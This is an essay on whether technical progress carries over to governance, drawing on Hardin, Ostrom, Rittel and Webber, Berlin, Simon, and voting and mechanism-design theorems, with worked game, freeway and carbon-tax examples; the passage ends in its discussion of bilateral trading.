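# Whether technical progress carries over to problems of social organisation and governance

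## What does it mean to ask whether technical progress carries over to governance?

Technical progress is growth in practical know-how about the physical world and machines, such as how to smelt steel, vaccinate a child or write a program that sorts a list. Governance is making rules, settling disputes and acting together, in fishing villages as much as in parliaments. Technical know-how has grown enormously over the past two centuries, though unevenly. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasts great advances against disease with little progress in how people educate children. Few people would say that governance has improved as much as technical know-how, and scholars disagree about whether it lags because of the nature of its problems or only because solutions are hard to test and carry out. The disagreement matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding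 up mathematics and software, because nobody yet knows how much a machine that proves theorems would help with a school system or a peace treaty.

### The question after Apollo

The question took its popular form in 1969, when people asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its poor city districts. During the Apollo 10 flight that May, civil rights pickets in Houston demanded housing on Earth instead of bases on the Moon. The Nation reported black Americans' wry comments about a country that could send men to the Moon but could not find jobs for its black population. On 15 July, the day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led twenty-five poor families and two mule-drawn wagons to a field outside the Kennedy Space Center. As Maher (2018) recounts in *Grounding the Space Race*, Abernathy said he had not come to protest against the launch. He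 wanted NASA's scientists "to tackle problems we face in society". Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, walked out to meet him and replied that poverty was so great a problem that it made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*.

Newspaper columnists were more hopeful. Tom Wicker of the New York Times credited the landing to concentration of effort and control, and thought the same concentration might bring similar success in "some useful earthly project". North (1969), in *The Mythology of Spaceship Earth*, took the editorial writers to be assuming "that the ability to fly a rocket implies the ability to organize a society".

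Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, tested that assumption against the history of the decision itself. When President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to anything in space, his advisers could give a fairly precise answer. A NASA task force had concluded by the end of February that a landing by 1967 was feasible. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun reported that the job needed about ten times the performance of existing Soviet rockets, and no new principle stood in the way. Logsdon argues that nobody could have answered nearly as precisely if the question had involved control over human behaviour. He expected the "Apollo approach" to fail wherever the goal required large changes in deep-seated behaviour, and he gave racial prejudice as an example. Logsdon argues from one success and lists the unsuitable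 cases without examining them. Still, Wicker's explanation leaves out that effort and control came after a judgment that a landing was feasible, and for many social goals no one is in a position to make that kind of judgment.

### Four terms and one game

A *technical problem* has an agreed goal and an agreed test of whether a proposed solution meets it. Apollo was about as pure an example as governments ever take on. Its goal was to put a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970, and anyone with a television could see whether it succeeded.

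In a *coordination problem*, each party acts sensibly for itself, but all end up worse off than they could be. *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) opens with the example of the Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England where every crew gained by landing more fish. By 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock had dropped to a quarter of their 1960s level.

An *institution* is a set of rules, formal or customary, that shapes how people deal with one another, together with whatever enforces it. Metered parking is a small example, in which drivers pay for the space and a warden fines those who don't. A *collective decision* is a choice that binds a group whose members may want different things. When a county votes on whether to keep a valley wild or build ski lodges there, the result also binds the people who voted against it.

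Coordination problems can persist even when everyone involved knows the answer. In a small game that illustrates this, two rivals each decide whether to hold back or to race, say in building weapons. The numbers are what each rival gains.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

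If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does one point better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other.

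Neither rival has made a mistake. Both can read the table, both can see that 3 each is the best joint result, and each can know that the other sees it too. A promise to hold back changes none of the numbers, so it gives the other side no new reason to hold back. A fine on racing would. With a fine of 2, racing against a rival who holds back brings 2 instead of 4, and racing against a racer brings −1 instead of 1; holding back now wins in both cases, and any fine above 1 has the same effect. That takes a line of arithmetic. The trouble is that somebody has to detect the racing and collect the fine, and two sovereign states have nobody above them to do it. (The result also depends on the rivals playing once, caring only about their own score and having no means of binding themselves. Real rivals sometimes escape one or more of those conditions.)

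### Problems with no technical solution

Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, formerly the Pentagon's chief scientist, had spent their careers on American weapons. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) observed that American military power had grown steadily since the war, but so had the harm a Soviet attack could do. Such an attack could have caused millions of casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions later in the decade, and about 100 million by the time they wrote. Better defences could not solve the problem. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about one bomber in ten, but a defence that stopped nine in ten thermonuclear missiles would still have failed, and work on each new defence prompted the invention of decoys to defeat it. Both powers in the nuclear arms race therefore faced "steadily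 increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", a dilemma that in their professional judgment "has no technical solution".

The ecologist Garrett Hardin took up the phrase in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), defining a technical solution as one that requires a change "only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. His definition concerns the means of solving a problem, so a technical problem, as defined above, can have a solution that is not technical in his sense. A town that wants its river below a stated level of pollution has an agreed goal and an agreed test, but if the answer is a tax, Hardin would not count it as a technical solution.

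Hardin used tick-tack-toe to show that some problems have no technical solution. Nobody can force a win within the rules against an opponent who understands the game. His main example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

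Hardin did think such problems had solutions of another sort, and the ones he discussed were all institutions. He recommended private property for pastures, and taxes or coercive law for pollution. For crowded national parks he listed auctions, lotteries, queues and tests of merit, called them all objectionable, and said people had to choose anyway. He also gave an example of a town suspending an institution. Leominster, Massachusetts, put bags over its parking meters as a Christmas present to shoppers, which turned scarce spaces back into a commons in the weeks of heaviest demand. Wiesner and York were less gloomy than they appear in Hardin's quotation. Almost immediately after the quoted lines, they wrote that they were optimistic that a solution existed, and that the partial test ban treaty was a first step towards finding it.

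Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, accepted the arithmetic but objected to how people used it. In her version of the pasture, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their animals and nothing if neither does; if only one does, he loses 1 while the other makes 11. This is the same trap as the arms race. But people who share a pasture or a fishery can often change the terms they face, unlike the prisoners, who cannot change the prosecutor's terms because they are in jail.

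Her example was Alanya, in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked the inshore waters and in the early 1970s quarrelled, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before finding a scheme that worked. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for a list of named sites, spaced far enough apart that one net does not block the next. Every day each boat moves one site east, and after January one site west, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites as the fish migrate. Cheating is hard because the fisher with the right to a good site will be there early to claim it. The fishers dealt with the few infractions at the coffeehouse. The scheme needed no new equipment or central government inspector, although national law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", and the mayor receives a copy of the list each year.

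One fishery shows only that escape is possible. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) reports that many self-governing communities have looked after their resources for long periods, while others have failed to prevent overuse. The standard theory predicted failure everywhere, so even this mixed record counts against it. In experiments that Ostrom summarises in *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), isolated and anonymous players took too much from a common pool, as the theory predicts. When the experimenters merely let them talk, they took less and earned more between them, contrary to the theory. These findings may not extend far to Wiesner and York's problem, because a hundred fishers who drink coffee together can watch one another in a way that two nuclear powers cannot.

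### Going round the problem

Two years before Hardin's essay, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued nearly the opposite in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). He agreed that social problems were harder than technical ones, because solving them requires persuading many people to behave differently. Organising the Manhattan Project, by contrast, was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg suggested avoiding the need for persuasion with a *technological fix*, a device that removes a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or institutions. For example, if people insist on driving drunk, engineers can build cars in which they survive a crash.

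His most important candidate was the intrauterine device, which requires a woman to decide only once, whereas the contraceptive pill works only if she stays motivated to take it every day. He wanted the device to slow population growth, a problem that Hardin would soon declare had no technical solution. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world, through both contraception and changes in how many children people want, so the result doesn't fully vindicate either man.

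The two positions are closer than they look, because a device can change the numbers in the table. On Hardin's account, a factory pollutes because cleaning its waste costs more than its own share of the harm. If somebody invents a filter that makes cleaning cheaper than that share, the factory will install it without any law or change of heart. Hardin half conceded the point when he wrote that air and water "cannot readily be fenced", since what people can readily fence depends on their technology. His category therefore includes both problems that no invention can solve, such as how to force a win at tick-tack-toe, and problems that the right device might solve, such as the overuse of a pasture or the pollution of a river.

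Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes were "incomplete and metastable", tended to replace one social problem with another, and required social action to put into effect, but he thought they could buy time. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) reports that he hoped such fixes would give the big government laboratories a new "Apollo project". It also quotes the historian Thomas Hughes, who concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix" after looking at a number of cases.

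### Where the difference might lie

Part of the confusion comes from the word "solve", which covers at least four stages: finding an answer, agreeing what counts as an answer, testing it, and carrying it out. Social problems might differ from technical ones at some of these stages but not others.

Finding an answer can be slow in either case. The Alanya fishers took longer over their rota than NASA took to reach the Moon.

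Agreement on what counts as an answer looks like a bigger problem. Weinberg asked how anyone would know when a city was renewed, or its air clean enough. Apollo avoided this problem only because Kennedy had set the goal. Whether it was the right goal remained as open as any political question. Kennedy's budget director and an economic adviser both told him the money would do more good elsewhere, and Abernathy was still making a similar point on the eve of the launch.

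Testing is easier for engineers, who can fire a rocket on a stand and build another if it explodes. A city that reorganises its schools must wait years to see how the children turn out, and by then much else in their lives will have changed too. An answer must also be carried out, and in the prisoner's dilemma this is the only step that fails. The Moon landing needed money from Congress and the work of many contractors, but it did not need most Americans to change their habits.

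Which of three positions a person finds plausible depends largely on how much weight they put on each stage. The first is that technical problems and governance problems don't differ in any important way. Wicker's column comes close to this position, with the argument that governance lags because nobody has yet put comparable effort into it. If that is right, a large new supply of intelligence should speed up progress in governance much as it has in mathematics.

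A more cautious position is that social and technical problems differ only in degree. On this view, social problems go through the same stages as technical ones, but with slower tests, vaguer goals and more people to persuade. Logsdon leaned this way when he suggested that successful investment in behavioural science might bring confidence in "social engineering" closer to confidence in ordinary engineering. If so, extra intelligence helps, but progress can go no faster than the slowest stage allows.

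The remaining position is that the difference is one of kind. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic statement of this view in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture. He held that where people agree on ends, the only questions left concern means, and these are "capable of being settled by experts or machines". Politics begins where people disagree about the ends themselves, and cleverness about means does not help there. The two rivals in the table are a problem for this view. They agree on every fact and both prefer 3 each to 1 each, yet no expert can settle the matter by telling them so. A defender of Berlin can reply that they never shared an end, since each wants the highest score for itself. But then coordination problems are political too, including many that governments now hand to experts, such as fishing quotas and exhaust fumes.

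## Do questions of social organisation have right answers?

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought planners had gone wrong by assuming that they could solve social problems in the way scientists solve theirs. They set out this view in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), first presented in 1969. They credited the professions with paving the streets, piping in clean water and nearly ending the most feared diseases, at a time when almost everyone agreed on what needed doing. But by the late 1960s the public was protesting against the same professions over highways, urban renewal and school programmes.

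Rittel and Webber called the scientists' problems "tame". Someone solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound or looking for checkmate in five moves has a clear task, and others can tell whether it is done. Tame problems are therefore technical problems in the sense defined above. They called the planners' problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and included nearly every public policy issue, from routing a freeway to adjusting a tax rate.

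"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems. Some come mainly from disagreement about values, others from weak evidence, and the rest from actions that nobody can undo. To judge how far each property separates policy from technology, it helps to ask whether engineers face it too and whether it would go away if everyone wanted the same things.

### Contested values

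Rittel and Webber's first property of wicked problems is that they have no definitive formulation. If poverty means low income, its cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills. A lack of skills would point to a problem in education, but not to where in education it lies. The cause could also be poor health or where people live. Each way of stating the problem already points to a remedy, since anyone who blames poor mental health services has in effect proposed improving them. Planners therefore can't first define the problem and then solve it.

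Wicked problems also have no stopping rule like the one that tells a chess player a puzzle is solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also have no list of permitted moves. To reduce street crime, a city might disarm the police, as in England, repeal the laws against marijuana, give free loot to would-be thieves or shoot all criminals, and Rittel and Webber point out that nobody has written down which of these are not allowed. Finally, answers to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. Many people are entitled to judge a plan, but none of them can set the rules for judging it, and they judge by their own interests and beliefs.

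If everyone in a city wanted the same things, in the same order of importance, "better" would have one meaning, and shooting criminals would presumably no longer be considered. But even if residents agreed exactly on what poverty was and what they would give up to end it, they still wouldn't know whether to spend the money on schools or clinics, just as a doctor who knows only that a patient is always tired doesn't know what to treat. Engineering problems also lack a natural stopping point and a complete list of solutions. Engineers stop improving an engine when the budget runs out, and nobody has listed every possible bridge. So only one of these four properties depends entirely on values, namely that answers are good or bad instead of true or false.

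### Weak evidence

A planner cannot test a solution immediately, because its effects spread through many lives for years and late harms may outweigh early gains. The planner also cannot be sure of working at the right level, because every wicked problem can be a symptom of another. Street crime may be a symptom of moral decay, lack of opportunity, wealth, or poverty. Rittel and Webber add that a police chief, asked what is wrong with the police, will probably ask for better hardware. Each problem is also "essentially unique". San Francisco's subway may look like a good model for another city, but a difference in how people commute may matter more than all the similarities.

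The remaining property in this group is that people can explain the same facts in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more. Arrests rise, but so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even faster without the new officers, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too early to tell. They can also point to the arrests. Rittel and Webber contrast this with science, where, they say, a failed prediction refutes the hypothesis.

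Scientists do not always abandon a theory when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune. Unlike the police chief's supporters, they could check their excuse by pointing a telescope at the sky. Nobody can rerun the last five years of a city without the extra police, and this is a large part of why policy experiments are hard. Comparing the city with a similar one that hired no extra officers would be a partial substitute, and it would test all the excuses to some extent.

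All four of these difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed on goals. They also occur in engineering. Around 1930, chemists wanted a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, and chlorofluorocarbons met both requirements. More than forty years later, other chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The original problem was tame only if its scope was limited to the refrigerator. Weak evidence therefore makes policy harder than most engineering, often much harder, but the difference is one of degree.

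### Actions that nobody can undo

Every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because there is no way to practise without consequences. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then put the neighbourhood back, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. Rittel and Webber's tenth property, that the planner "has no right to be wrong", follows from this. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis turns out false, but planners are answerable to the people whose lives they change.

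This part of the argument is the weakest at distinguishing policy from technology. The first reactor of a new design is also a one-shot trial. Its builders can test the pumps separately and simulate the core, but they learn how the whole plant behaves only by running it, and a serious accident can leave land unusable for decades. The law holds engineers liable too, and the freeway is itself a piece of engineering. Some policies can also be revised. A legislature can change a tax rate again the following year, and the fishers of Alanya tried different arrangements for more than a decade before they settled on their rota. They could not get the lost seasons back, but each season was a small enough loss to risk. The danger of a trial depends mainly on its size, which planners can partly control, for instance by closing one street to cars before they close fifty.

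### What an optimisation model needs first

Rittel and Webber's case is strongest on the step before any calculation. An optimisation model searches a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure within certain limits. It cannot start until somebody has defined the options, the limits and the measure, and Rittel and Webber say that defining them "is the wicked part of the problem". They argue that the methods that had served the military and the space programme become usable only after someone has tamed the problem.

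Suppose a city can build a freeway along either of two routes. The direct route would save each of 50,000 daily drivers four minutes over the longer one, but would require demolishing 400 homes. A model that minimises driving time picks the direct route. If its designers add the rule that no homes may be demolished, it picks the longer one. They could instead let the model trade homes against time, but they would then have to state how many hours of driving a home is worth. The model can show that the direct route saves about 3,300 hours a day. Drivers and residents will probably disagree about whether that is worth 400 homes, and more computing power won't resolve that disagreement.

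Even so, Rittel and Webber may underrate the search that follows. A good search might find a third route that saves three of the four minutes and takes only ten homes. Drivers and residents might both accept it, even if they would never have agreed on how much driving time a home is worth.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026) makes the same complaint about current AI in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*. She argues that its methods suit tame problems, such as turning a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy, but fit badly where people disagree about the goal. One of her examples is the ranking of posts on social media, where platforms often measure success by clicks, shares and time spent. An audit of Twitter found that its ranking algorithm amplified emotionally charged and hostile content, and that users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. The algorithm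 did well on its own measure, and the fault lay with the people who chose engagement as that measure. A more capable algorithm with the same goal would therefore not obviously have served users better.

### Berlin on ends that conflict

Berlin said that experts can settle questions of means once people agree on ends, but later in the same lecture he gave a reason to doubt that agreement is enough. He held that there are many ultimate values, that some of them cannot all be fully achieved together, and that no single scale ranks them, a view philosophers call *value pluralism*. To suppose that one scale could grade all values, he said, is to treat a moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". Liberty can conflict with equality, justice with generosity, and loyalty to one's country with loyalty to one's friends. These conflicts arise within one person as well as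 between people. If every voter in a town wanted both less crime and fewer street cameras, the town would agree on its ends and still not know what to do.

He still thought some choices were better than others. For example, he accepted that compulsory schooling restricts freedom but defended it because he thought ignorance was worse. He criticised people who were so certain all values could finally be harmonised that they were ready to sacrifice living people to achieve it.

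His argument appeals to ordinary experience, which shows that people constantly have to give up one good thing for another but can't show on its own that they always will. Sometimes an invention eases the conflict, as when a cheap filter lets a town keep both its factory and its clean air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* also notes that his account of pluralism "contains many ambiguities". Two values may be impossible to satisfy together but still possible to compare. Even if no common scale exists, a plan that does worse than another on every value anyone holds is a wrong answer, and experts can often spot it. Pérez-Ortiz recommends that AI researchers draw what economists call a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. This rules out the plainly wrong options and leaves the people affected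 to choose among the rest.

Berlin also considered an objection from the other side, that even "saintly anarchists" who agreed about ultimate purposes would have constitutional and legislative problems. He called this a mistake, since their problems would be technical. The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), which disputed James Madison's line that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. *Why not anarchism?* (2022) defends roughly Madison's side, arguing that people who fully complied with justice could do without a state.

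A simple case at least partly supports Kavka. Two saints driving towards each other need to know which side of the road to keep to. They share all the same goals, but no expert can discover that the left is correct, because either side works as long as both drivers choose the same one. Somebody has to pick a side, or a custom has to develop. That requires an institution, though not necessarily a government with police. So a group can agree about everything that matters and still face a question with no single right answer.

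### Simon's sliding scale

In the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, denied that there was any sharp boundary of this kind. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) he listed the usual requirements for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test, which a machine could apply, for any proposed solution. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the permitted moves and any knowledge gained along the way. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the solver's representation must accurately predict how the world will respond. All this must take only a practicable amount of computing.

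Simon then showed that even the standard examples fall short. A program can perfectly test a proof in formal logic by checking every line. But a person looking for the proof may borrow an idea from a quite different proof, or reason about the logical system from outside, and nobody can list such ideas in advance. Programs of the day usually failed on difficult theorems, and people said they lacked ingenuity, which Simon thought generally meant stepping outside the problem as stated. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it, so players rely on rough estimates. Over a whole game, moves are irrevocable and their consequences often surprise the player, who has to keep redefining the problem. On Simon's account, then, chess has two of Rittel and Webber's supposed marks of wickedness, irreversible action and a shifting formulation, although they had used it as an example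 of a tame problem.

Simon went on to show how people handle problems that have very little structure. An architect asked for an original house starts with only a few wishes and a budget, and the building might be made of wood, plexiglass or even ice. The architect breaks the job into manageable parts. For example, a heating system has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside, and an engineer can work out whether it will. Simon found the same pattern in a British official's account of how the navy designed a battleship in the 1920s. The First Sea Lord set out the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Specialists in engines, ordnance, torpedoes and signalling then worked on their own parts. When their requirements clashed, they met to find the compromises that would harm the ship least. Some fourteen departments helped settle the final details.

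Simon concluded from this that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanism to deal with ill-structured problems. He was right at least that machines can handle such problems, since programs now turn loosely worded requests into working software. Their methods, however, are very different from the ones he described.

His argument works well against several of the ten properties. Designers routinely cope with an open-ended set of options, an unclear stopping point and a problem that changes as they work on it. The argument works much less well against conflicting values. The architect has a client, and the navy's departments disagreed about how to build a ship that they all wanted, then the Board of Admiralty approved the finished design. But residents in the path of a freeway may not want it at all. A legislature can overrule them, as the Board could overrule the torpedo department, but that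 ends the dispute without showing that the decision was correct.

### How wicked are wicked problems?

Later scholars have criticised the concept itself. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they thought few policy problems, if any, had all the attributes on the list. The survey measured perceptions, and a problem might still be wicked with only six of the ten properties. Even so, the result is hard to square with Rittel and Webber's statement that nearly all policy issues are wicked. The Institute for Futures Studies, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, blames the concept on an outdated pessimism about the social sciences, while granting that templates and simple rules won't solve complex problems. According to the political scientist Brian Head, the first generation of scholars who took up the idea tended to treat wicked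 problems as a separate category that needed special collaborative processes.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'*, reject the notion of wickedness altogether and propose a replacement. They attribute the difficulty of a problem to the distance between the people asking about it. This distance is mainly political and shows in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem becomes highly "problematic", in their term, only when the parties stay too far apart to reach even a partial answer. Officials can often shorten the distance by splitting a question up, closing some of the smaller questions and leaving others open until there is something people can act on.

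Rittel and Webber's own history fits this account rather well. They recalled that a few years earlier nearly all Americans had agreed on full employment, high productivity and more consumer goods, and that the agreement was now breaking down over pollution and welfare payments. In those few years, people's wants and their knowledge of the effects of making goods had changed, though the nature of production had not. If such changes can turn a tame problem into a wicked one, wickedness is not a fixed property of the problem, and it should sometimes be possible to turn a wicked problem into a tame one.

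Newer schemes for classifying policy problems separate complexity in the system itself from differences between the parties. *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026), by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco of the Dutch research organisation TNO, reviews 25 ways of classifying such problems and finds this distinction repeatedly. A summary by ANZSOG, a school of government, *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), applies it to the Covid-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people was fairly simple in both respects. Rules for remote work caused a good deal of argument, though the system behind them was manageable. Protecting the public's mental health was hard in both respects. The summary places the allocation of hospital resources among problems that need heavy modelling but involve little dispute. That holds while there are enough beds, but even a well-classified problem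 may change character when resources run short. Once two patients need the same ventilator, someone has to decide whether age should count, and simulation won't settle that.

### Can a majority get it wrong?

Rittel and Webber assume that where people's values differ, nobody can say which group is right. Philosophers who defend an *epistemic* theory of democracy disagree. They think political questions can have better and worse answers that do not depend on the vote, and that democracy is justified partly because it tends to find the better ones.

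In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, a government could choose between two policies by tossing a coin, which gives both sides an equal chance. Most people would think this a bad way to make laws, because a coin takes no account of reasons. Estlund infers that people expect discussion and voting to produce better decisions than chance, and judging decisions as better requires a standard independent of the vote. He suggests that some outcomes, such as famine, genocide and economic collapse, are bad on any reasonable standard. A sceptic can answer that votes beat coins merely because votes respond to what people want, but this doesn't fit every case, since few people now think that legislatures made slavery right by voting to protect it.

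Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), adds an account of how ordinary citizens could get things right. She draws on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, but puts more weight on diversity, because people who think differently make different mistakes and notice different things. Under Condorcet's theorem, if 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Voters who read the same newspapers do not judge independently. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, so it cannot be evidence that one exists.

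The epistemic theorists may well be right that political questions have correct answers, but that would not make politics a technical matter, because people can still disagree about how to check an answer. The abolitionists were right about slavery, but they had no test that slaveholders would accept, whereas a mathematician can give a proof that any competent rival must accept. Rittel and Webber noted that social science had found no formula for the best state of a society. A voting rule cannot supply the missing test either, since Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

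### Setting a carbon tax

Rittel and Webber's argument holds only in a narrower form than they claimed, but that form still applies to much of politics. Many policy questions have a factual part, with an answer that may be very hard to find, and a value part, with no agreed answer. The two are usually mixed together, and a carbon tax shows how one might separate them.

Economists commonly recommend a tax equal to the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose, for simplicity, that a tonne emitted today does all its harm in a hundred years, when it will cost people $1,000. How much people should pay now to prevent that depends partly on how rich those future people will be. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people then will be about 7.2 times as rich as people today. If a dollar also matters half as much to someone with twice the income, their loss of $1,000 weighs as much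 as a loss of $138 today, and the tax should be $138.

In that figure, the well-being of a person born in the next century has the same weight as that of a person alive now. Some people think well-being should count for less the further off it is. If it counts 1 per cent less for each year of delay, the tax drops to $51. The table also shows the results for slower growth.

| | Later people count equally | Well-being counts 1% less per year of delay |
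|---|---|---|
| **Incomes grow 1% a year** | $370 | $137 |
| **Incomes grow 2% a year** | $138 | $51 |

The rows differ on a factual question, the growth rate. Nobody knows today which rate is nearer the truth, but in a hundred years anyone will be able to look it up. The columns differ on a moral question, which no records will ever settle. In this example, the factual dispute changes the tax as much as the moral one does. Better forecasting would therefore help a great deal in choosing a row, but a government would still have to choose a column.

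Other parts of the decision separate in the same way. How far a $50 tax would cut emissions and which households would pay most are factual questions. Whether to share out the revenue equally, cut income tax or compensate rural people who have to drive is largely a question of values. The two kinds of question never separate completely. The $1,000 of harm includes deaths and perhaps lost species, and somebody had to put a price on them. The rule that a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich is also a moral judgment, though it looks like arithmetic.

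People can sometimes agree on a tax while disagreeing about both future growth and what they owe to later generations. A legislator who expects slow growth and cares less about distant generations arrives at $137, while one who expects faster growth and counts everyone equally arrives at $138. They could vote for the same bill, which would be a partial answer of the kind Turnbull and Hoppe have in mind. But an agency that publishes only the $138 figure has taken a position on both questions, and a citizen who objects to the number can't tell which position to dispute.

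## Which questions about institutions can mathematics settle?

A legislature that has agreed on a carbon tax still has to decide what to do with the money. Suppose three members rank three options: paying everyone an equal dividend, cutting income tax, and compensating rural drivers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Dividend | Tax cut | Compensation |
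| **Member 2** | Tax cut | Compensation | Dividend |
| **Member 3** | Compensation | Dividend | Tax cut |

Members 1 and 3 prefer the dividend to the tax cut, members 1 and 2 prefer the tax cut to compensation, and members 2 and 3 prefer compensation to the dividend. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a possibility Condorcet pointed out in 1785. If the chair puts the options to the vote two at a time, the one introduced last wins. For instance, the dividend beats the tax cut and then loses to compensation. A chair who knows the members' rankings can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

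This trouble comes from the voting rule, and anyone can confirm it by counting. Much of institutional design is like this. Once people have decided what a rule must achieve and what to assume about those who live under it, whether such a rule exists is a fully technical problem, and proof is the agreed test of an answer.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow reached his theorem by writing down conditions that a good voting method should meet and asking which methods met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five. The method must work for any rankings that people might hold. It must produce a ranking for the group, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must place that option higher. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want. The group's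 ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, never cycles but breaks the independence condition. In the table above, every option scores three points. If members 1 and 3 move the tax cut to the top and member 2 moves it to the bottom, the tax cut scores four, compensation three and the dividend two. Compensation now ranks above the dividend, although no member has changed the order in which they rank those two.

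Arrow's theorem requires a voting rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, but real preferences often have some order to them. The political scientist William Riker's conclusion from the theorem, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, therefore seems too strong. Suppose three residents want speed limits of 20, 30 and 50 miles an hour, and each prefers limits closer to their own favourite. Then 30 beats any other limit in a head-to-head vote. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, the middle favourite always wins and no cycle arises.

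Other ways to avoid Arrow's result are less attractive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out what happens if the group may rate A level with B, and B level with C, but still put A above C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, meeting Arrow's other conditions then requires an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they agree. Any one of them can also stop the group from preferring an option they dislike.

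### Why no voting rule guarantees honesty

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but voters may not report them truthfully. Suppose a committee of seven votes on proposals A, B and C, with ties going to A. Three members vote for A and three for B. The seventh likes C best, then B, then A. If the seventh member votes honestly for C, A and B tie and A wins, so that member does better by voting for B, which then wins.

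Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't entirely remove the temptation to vote dishonestly. Their theorem covers every rule that uses ranked ballots to pick a single winner without chance, provided voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets their way or a voter can sometimes do better by lying.

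This theorem doesn't apply to the town choosing a speed limit either. If the town adopts the middle of the stated favourites, the resident who wants 50 gains nothing by asking for 90, because the middle is still 30. If it took the average, asking for 90 would raise the limit from 33 to 47. A town can also get around the theorem by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. Nobody then has a reason to lie, but the town may end up with a choice that nearly everyone hates.

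### A buyer, a seller and two secrets

Money makes compromise easier, since the person who gains most from a decision can pay the others. But it doesn't remove the problem of private information, even between two people. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. They proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then, unless an outsider adds money or somebody has to take part at an expected loss.

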